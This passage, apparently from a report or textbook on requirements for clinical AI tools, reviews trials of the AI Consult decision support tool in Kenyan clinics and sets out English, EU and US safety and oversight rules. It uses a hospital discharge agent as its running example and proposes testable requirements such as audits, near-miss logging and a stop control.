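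*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on 39,849 visits, in which officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study attributes these reductions to the way the tool fits into officers' work and the active effort to get them to use it. OpenAI, whose model runs AI Consult, carried out the study with Penda, so both had an interest in a good result.

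A later randomised trial allows a more cautious judgement. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which used GPT-4o, from April to July 2025. The trial had outside funding. OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, but had given Penda computing credits and technical help. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

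The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an emergency or a missed diagnosis that caused problems. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Officers with and without the tool were unevenly spread across the clinics; at one clinic, those with it saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

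The trial did not show that patients did better, and it makes a large benefit unlikely. It could not have detected a small benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. The 14-day limit also leaves out some of the most valuable catches. A baby with an undiagnosed heart defect might seem well for months, so Njeri's patient might never have been counted as a failure.

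The officers' notes did improve. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, officers with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Some of this improvement may have come from officers copying the AI's suggestions into the record, which the software let them do. But antibiotic prescribing for fever and treatment of high blood pressure did not measurably improve. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the language model cost four cents.

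The most useful result for requirements is that officers often did not fully use good advice on red alerts. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in about 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72%. Underuse of good advice was a larger problem here than acceptance of bad advice, which is the concern of much of the research on automation bias.

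Some officers may have had reasons that the panel could not see, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. The trial deliberately added no incentives or enforcement, because the researchers wanted to know how the tool worked in routine care. The "active effort" that the earlier study praises may therefore be part of what makes the tool effective. Neither study compared different ways of introducing it, so this remains a guess. A requirement could at least find out why officers ignore red alerts:

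> When an officer closes a visit with a red alert unresolved, the system shall prompt the officer for a reason, with the choices "test not available", "patient declined" and "I disagree". Each month, a senior clinician shall review 50 of these visits. If the officer was wrong in more than 10 of them, the clinic shall change the alert, the training or the supply of tests.

The safety panel reviewed red alerts, but the most dangerous mistake the tool could make is probably showing a green light for a wrong treatment, because the officer then has no reason to look again. A clinic should therefore also review a random sample of visits that received a green light.

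A simple configuration error during the trial also gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits before staff corrected it. It did little damage to the trial, but the same kind of error could give a discharge agent permissions that its delegation policy forbids. Testers should check who has access before release and after every update.

### Keeping a record of near misses

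A near miss is an error that somebody catches before it harms a patient. Near misses are more common than injuries and could help a hospital spot problems early, but ordinary records often leave them out. Suppose an AI draft gives the woman's apixaban dose as 5 mg, and her doctor corrects it to 2.5 mg before signing. If the system keeps only the signed summary, the record won't show the error, and a year later nobody can tell whether it was the only one of its kind or one of 50.

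The Stanford pilot depended on doctors to report problems, and they seldom commented on drafts they had discarded. Corrections are a better source because they need no extra work from the doctor. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) counted the revisions that a supervising senior doctor required in discharge letters at a German eye hospital. A hospital could collect something similar from every discharge:

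> The system shall keep each draft, including unused drafts, with the signed summary for 12 months. When a clinician changes or adds a medicine, dose, allergy or appointment, the system shall record the change. Each week, a pharmacist shall review these changes and mark those that corrected an error.

Keeping the drafts reduces privacy, so the hospital would have to limit who can read them. It would also have to keep them out of staff appraisals, or doctors might avoid making corrections that reflect badly on a colleague's notes.

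If doctors make fewer corrections, the agent may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. A hospital can distinguish the two by auditing a random sample of approved summaries, which it needs to do anyway to estimate how many errors its clinicians catch.

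## Legal duties and audits of compliance

Most of the requirements proposed so far are voluntary for hospitals and developers. The law imposes others, which it divides between the company that makes the software and the hospital that uses it. England expects both to document how they control the risks. The European Union has passed detailed rules on human oversight, but they do not apply to medical devices until 2028. In the United States, a developer's duties depend largely on whether its software counts as a medical device.

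### Two standards in England

England has two clinical safety standards for health IT, both published by the Data Coordination Board (DCB). DCB0129 is for manufacturers, and DCB0160 is for hospitals and other care organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026), they cover systems including electronic patient records and clinical decision support. The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018.

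Under either standard, an organisation has to produce three main documents.

| Document | Purpose | Example for a discharge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical risk management plan | Sets out who will do the safety work and how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable | Nobody may accept a risk of severe harm without the medical director's agreement |
| Hazard log | Lists each hazard with its causes, its controls and the remaining risk | An entry for tasks that the agent hands back and nobody takes over |
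| Clinical safety case report | Summarises the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough | Explains why the controls are sufficient for use on adult medical wards |

Each organisation also has to appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety who oversees this work.

Makers of medical devices often also follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains why this is not enough in England. ISO 14971 does not require a clinical safety officer, and it lets the manufacturer keep most of its risk documents private, whereas DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to give the hospital its safety case report.

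The standards apply to a drug interaction checker inside an electronic prescribing system, and almost certainly to a discharge agent that reads the patient record and drafts documents in it. They do not apply to software inside a physical device, such as an insulin pump, or to standalone medical software that is not part of a health IT system.

### Passing a risk from maker to hospital

When safety depends on something the hospital must do, the manufacturer has to tell the hospital about it. Shahidipour calls these actions transferred risk control measures, and the hospital has to assess them and put them into effect.

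Suppose an agent refers a disputed dose back to a doctor who swapped shifts that morning and is asleep at home. The two organisations might divide responsibility for this hazard as follows.

| | Manufacturer, under DCB0129 | Hospital, under DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The named doctor does not respond | The rota in the agent is out of date |
| Control | After 30 minutes, the agent offers the task to the doctor on duty | The ward manager enters every swap before the shift begins |
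| Evidence | Tests with unanswered hand-backs | A comparison of 50 shifts in the agent's rota with the staff who worked them |

The manufacturer's control fails if the rota also names the wrong doctor on duty, so the manufacturer has to tell the hospital in its safety case report to keep the rota current. In Zave and Jackson's formula, a current rota is one of the assumptions in D, but now a particular person is responsible for keeping it current.

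A manufacturer can use one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own DCB0160 assessment because the risk depends on local practice. An agent that relies on the rota, for example, poses a different risk where doctors swap shifts every day than where they rarely do. A hospital that never asks for the manufacturer's report may not discover that the agent relies on the rota.

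### From "have regard to" to "must comply"

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 originally required NHS bodies to "have regard to" standards like these. That generally means taking a standard into account, with some freedom to depart from it for a good reason. On 7 July 2025, a change in the law replaced this requirement with a duty to comply. A second change, on 5 February 2026, made it possible to extend the duty to IT suppliers.

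NHS England says that health and care bodies must continue to have regard to the current versions of the two standards, and that future revisions will probably use the stronger powers. It also calls the standards mandatory, which sounds stricter than the present duty to have regard to them. A hospital that ignored them without a good reason would still find that hard to defend.

Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. Every group wanted clinical risk management to remain mandatory. The manufacturers' support makes this agreement more persuasive, because they would bear much of the cost. Participants widely supported stricter rules for riskier products, as there are for medical devices. All the groups found important gaps, including in the governance of AI and in how complex systems interact,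 and they considered current compliance checks insufficient.

A public consultation on revising the standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England promised to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed approach.

### Asking hospitals for their safety documents

Nobody monitors compliance centrally, so for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. They asked how many digital health technologies each organisation used and how many of these had safety case reports under the two standards. Of the 204 organisations that replied, 178 gave at least some figures, covering 14,747 deployments. A product used at 50 hospitals counts as 50 deployments, because each hospital has to assess it separately.

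| Safety case reports | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and hospital's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Hospital's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question.

The median organisation had both reports for 25.6% of its technologies, compared with 17.3% for all deployments together, probably because organisations with more technologies tended to have assessed a smaller share of them. For example, if one hospital has assessed 5 of its 10 systems and another 10 of its 100, their average rate is 30%, but only 14% of all the systems have been assessed. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, and the largest trust among them had 50 technologies. Sixteen did not have both reports for any of their technologies.

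Oskrochi and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 deployments lack documented assurance. The organisations that answered all the questions reported 5,982, and the researchers assumed a similar proportion elsewhere. The estimate may well be right, or even too low, since organisations that cannot find their records are unlikely to have documented assurance better than the others did.

The definition of a health technology is a bigger source of uncertainty. One trust reported three technologies and another 1,115, a difference that the trusts' sizes alone can hardly explain. One respondent counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). Oskrochi and colleagues use the standards' broad definition, which includes purchasing and clerical software, whereas later NHS guidance focuses on technology that influences direct care. The 70% figure overstates the danger to patients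 if many of the missing reports concern purchasing software, but it could understate the danger if trusts left clinical systems out of their totals.

### Missing papers and harm to patients

The study covers all digital health technology, so it does not show how many AI systems lack a safety case. A missing document also does not prove that a system is dangerous or that nobody assessed it. One organisation said that it did not ask suppliers for DCB0129 documents when buying software, and that suppliers should provide them by default. Some of those suppliers may have had good reports that the organisation never saw.

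Some NHS safety officers argue that older systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can stay hidden for a long time. An error in a British heart risk calculator went undiscovered from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. A Cerner electronic record system sent referrals and medication orders to the wrong places, which led to at least 149 cases of patient harm. A lack of complaints is therefore not proof of safety, though a safety case might not have caught either fault.

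The Cerner example is especially relevant to a discharge agent. If a nursing referral goes to the wrong inbox, it can still look complete to the ward that sent it, and the patient may be the first to notice the error, when no nurse arrives.

The study also did not assess the quality of the existing reports. Oskrochi and colleagues describe barely changed templates and safety cases copied from other hospitals. Liberati and colleagues found that even hospital teams supported by a safety programme struggled to write a convincing argument. The proportion of technologies with a good safety case is therefore probably well below 17%.

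Two of the four researchers have a financial interest in the subject. Oskrochi works as a paid clinical safety officer for digital health companies, and Keith Grimes owns a consultancy that sells clinical safety services. Both could benefit from the recommendation to train more safety officers, but the counts come from the organisations' official replies.

### Who has time to do the work?

In August 2026, BMJ Group announced a follow-up study by the same researchers on why compliance is so low. On average, NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers, and integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services, had 0.4. These figures probably overstate the time available, because most officers also had another job. At 11 organisations, a senior leader such as the chief nurse held the role.

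A rough calculation shows how little time this leaves. The average trust in the original study had 107 technologies. If a full-time officer works 220 days a year:

1.3 × 220 / 107 ≈ 2.7 days

An officer would have less than three days a year for each technology, including writing the safety case, reviewing updates and investigating incidents. The two averages behind this figure come from slightly different groups of trusts. A simple system may need only a few hours, but a discharge agent connected to the patient record, insurers or care providers could easily take weeks, leaving less time for the other 106 technologies.

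Training is also short. According to Oskrochi and colleagues, it typically lasts 9 to 12 hours, much of it online. After this training, the officer may have to tell a chief executive to delay a launch.

The researchers found that the causes reinforce one another. Staff misunderstand the standards, keep poor records, assess products too late and treat safety work as an extra duty. They want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, to enforce the standards, and they want one central assessment of each product alongside local risk management. A central assessment would save many hospitals from repeating the same work, but it would not show whether a ward keeps its rota up to date.

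An audit that only counts documents would miss that as well. A hospital could set itself a stricter rule:

> The hospital shall not switch on the agent until its clinical safety officer has the manufacturer's current safety case report and has named a person responsible for each transferred control. Every six months, an auditor from outside the project shall choose ten controls at random and ask the person responsible for each to demonstrate it. If any control does not work, the hospital shall suspend the functions that depend on it.

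To test the rota control, the auditor could ask which doctor is on duty and check whether the agent has the same doctor listed. This takes a few minutes and provides better evidence than the existence of a report.

### The EU's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, here the hospital. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) sets out who is responsible for what. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand, interpret and override its output, and to interrupt the system.

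Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents (European Commission, *Article 26*). If the hospital identifies a risk, it must also suspend use (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The EU AI Act, Stakeholder Needs, and Explainable AI*).

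The word "authority" could matter on a ward, where a nurse may know how to stop an agent but hesitate because a consultant started it. Only the hospital can make clear that she may use the stop button the provider supplies.

Hummel and colleagues analysed a tool in development that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, to help coordinators decide who can leave. They found that the Act focuses on providers and deployers and contains few duties based on the needs of the people who use the system. A provider could document the model thoroughly and still give a coordinator an explanation that does not help them choose between two patients. Even a team that aims only to comply therefore needs to elicit requirements from users.

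### Turning one clause into a test

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a person must be able to interrupt a system, or what should happen to half-finished work. For a discharge agent, an engineer might write:

> While the agent is working on a discharge, any clinician treating the patient shall be able to stop it from the patient's record in one step. Within 10 seconds, the agent shall stop starting new actions in any system. Within one minute, it shall list the actions it has completed, those it has left unfinished and the person who must deal with each. The discharge summary shall stay in draft, and the agent shall not resume until a clinician restarts it.

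The time limits are examples. A tester could use these four cases.

| What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Stops the agent while it is filling in an insurer's form | The insurer receives nothing, and the list shows the form as unfinished |
| Stops it just after it has reserved a nursing place | The list shows the reservation, when it expires and which planner is responsible |
| Stops it while the booking system is offline | No booking appears when the system comes back |
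| Asks a nurse new to the ward to stop it without help | She succeeds within 30 seconds |

The offline test matters because an agent may have queued a booking request before it was stopped. If the queue keeps running, the booking will still go through after everyone believes the work has stopped.

To meet its own duty under Article 26, the hospital could add a requirement that clinicians need no permission to stop the agent. An auditor can check this by asking ten nurses on different shifts whether they may stop it and how. Passing all these tests would show that people can interrupt the agent, but not that they notice when they should do so. The experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that they do.

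### How the AI Act fits the device rules

Medical software in the EU already has to comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which covers clinical safety and performance. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an AI system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments authorise to check products. Most AI medical devices need this assessment, so both laws apply to them.

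Shojaei and colleagues compared the duties that the MDR and the AI Act impose after a product goes on sale, with an AI system that reads prostate scans as their example, and sorted them into ten groups. Both laws cover serious incidents and monitoring plans, but detailed duties on human oversight come almost entirely from the AI Act. Only the MDR requires manufacturers to report a significant rise in *non-serious* incidents. If a discharge agent counted as a device, reports under the MDR could therefore reveal a growing number of wrong appointment times, while the AI Act would require that staff be able to stop the agent from making more.

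In the prostate example, the AI's result becomes the final diagnosis when it is confident that the patient has no significant cancer. A radiologist reviews only the other scans. Shojaei and colleagues find that guidance on human oversight is still limited. This is a serious gap for such a system because radiologists cannot override results they do not review. A hospital could at least have radiologists review a random sample of the scans that the system cleared.

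### Which date applies to medical devices?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set this date in July 2026. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the date is 2 December 2027. Dennstädt and colleagues published their compliance guidance for hospitals a few weeks before the amendment, so it still gives the old deadline of August 2026.

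In one EU study, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the EU AI Act. The delay to some of its requirements gives the rest more time to prepare, but hospitals already have to support AI literacy among their staff. Under the amended law, they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The high-risk duties will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. This exemption covers every copy of a product, including those sold later. A hospital could therefore buy an agent in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and neither the hospital nor the manufacturer would have these duties as long as the design stayed the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline may apply to many public hospitals.

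The exemption spares manufacturers from redesigning products that may work well. It also gives them a reason to launch before August 2028 and avoid major improvements afterwards, even though the software needs updating as medical practice changes.

The duties could still shrink. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where the device rules already give equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. The articles it may limit include Article 14 but not Article 26. The case for limiting Article 14 looks weak, because Shojaei and colleagues found little about human oversight in the MDR. Taylor Wessing notes that a separate December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI and leave the AI Act a much smaller role. A developer would be wise to build the stop control anyway, because a hospital needs one whichever law applies.

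### What American clinicians must be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but FDA guidance explains that a law of 2016 took some decision support out of that category. Software is not a device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
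2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The guidance replaced a version from 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the old version held back innovation by adding unnecessary conditions that were not in the law.

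Several of the FDA's examples resemble parts of a discharge agent. Software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up to help a clinician assemble discharge papers can meet the first three criteria. So can warnings that help with medication reconciliation. A sepsis alarm does not qualify, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and the decision is urgent.

A small design choice can determine whether software meets the third criterion. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But if both 2.5 mg and 5 mg of apixaban are reasonable for the woman with pneumonia, an agent that showed the doctor both doses would probably meet the criterion, while one that picked a dose might not.

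For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends giving clinicians four kinds of information.

| Information | Example for a discharge agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Drafts medicines lists for doctors on adult medical wards |
| Inputs and the quality they need | Ward chart, family doctor's list and pharmacy record, all updated within 24 hours |
| How the developers built and tested it | A plain-language account of the method, the patients in the data and the groups for whom it works less well |
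| What is known and unknown about this patient | "Nobody has recorded asking about medicines she buys herself" |

The last row might have led the doctor to discover the ibuprofen.

These are recommendations about what to show, and developers may use another approach. FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design works, but it sets no minimum number of errors that clinicians must catch. The lack of a minimum matters because explanations did little to help clinicians notice bad advice in the experiments described earlier.

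The FDA warns that urgency makes automation bias worse, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion. But the problem can persist even when doctors have time. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors had about 12 minutes for each patient, and those who received faulty advice still did worse.

The guidance is not legally binding and does not recommend that hospitals test software on their own patients. If a product is not a device, its maker does not need FDA's permission to sell it, so the hospital may be the first organisation outside the company to examine it. Epic's sepsis model needed a different threshold at each hospital, which suggests that skipping this examination would be a mistake.

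### One discharge agent under three sets of rules

Suppose the agent compares medicines lists and drafts the discharge summary for a doctor. It cannot sign anything or contact the patient.

| | England | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these rules apply? | Yes, because the agent is part of the hospital's IT and influences care | Yes, if its intended use makes it a medical device that needs outside assessment | FDA's device rules apply if it fails any of the four criteria |
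| What the maker must show | A safety case report | Compliance with the MDR now and with the AI Act from August 2028 | For a device, whatever evidence FDA requires. Otherwise, the basis of each recommendation |
| To whom | The hospital | Usually a notified body, and the authorities on request | FDA for a device, otherwise the clinician |
| What the hospital must show | Its own safety case for its own wards | From August 2028, competent oversight, monitoring, logs and incident reports | Nothing under this guidance |
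| To whom | Its own senior managers, with no routine outside check | The authorities, and the provider when there is a risk or incident | Nobody under this guidance |

England's written rules currently require the most of hospitals, but its checks on whether hospitals comply are the weakest. The EU has the strongest outside checks on the maker. In the United States, an agent that meets the four criteria can be used on a ward without any outside assessment, so the hospital has to decide how much evidence to demand. A hospital under any of the three systems could ask for the documents that the other two require. For example, an American hospital could make a DCB0129-style hazard log a condition of purchase.

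The answers also depend on the agent's authority tiers. If the hospital later lets the agent send instructions straight to patients, FDA would probably treat that function as a device, because recommendations to patients do not qualify for the exemption. FDA does not enforce all its device rules for every such product, so the maker would have to check which apply. In England, both safety cases would need to cover patients who misunderstand a message when no nurse is there to explain it. In the EU, the new purpose could change the agent's classification. Someone with access to the settings might make this change in a minute, so the delegation policy should prevent it from happening unnoticed:

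> Nobody shall give the agent authority for a new action until the manufacturer has confirmed in writing that the action falls within the product's intended use, and the hospital has updated its hazard log and its record of which laws apply.
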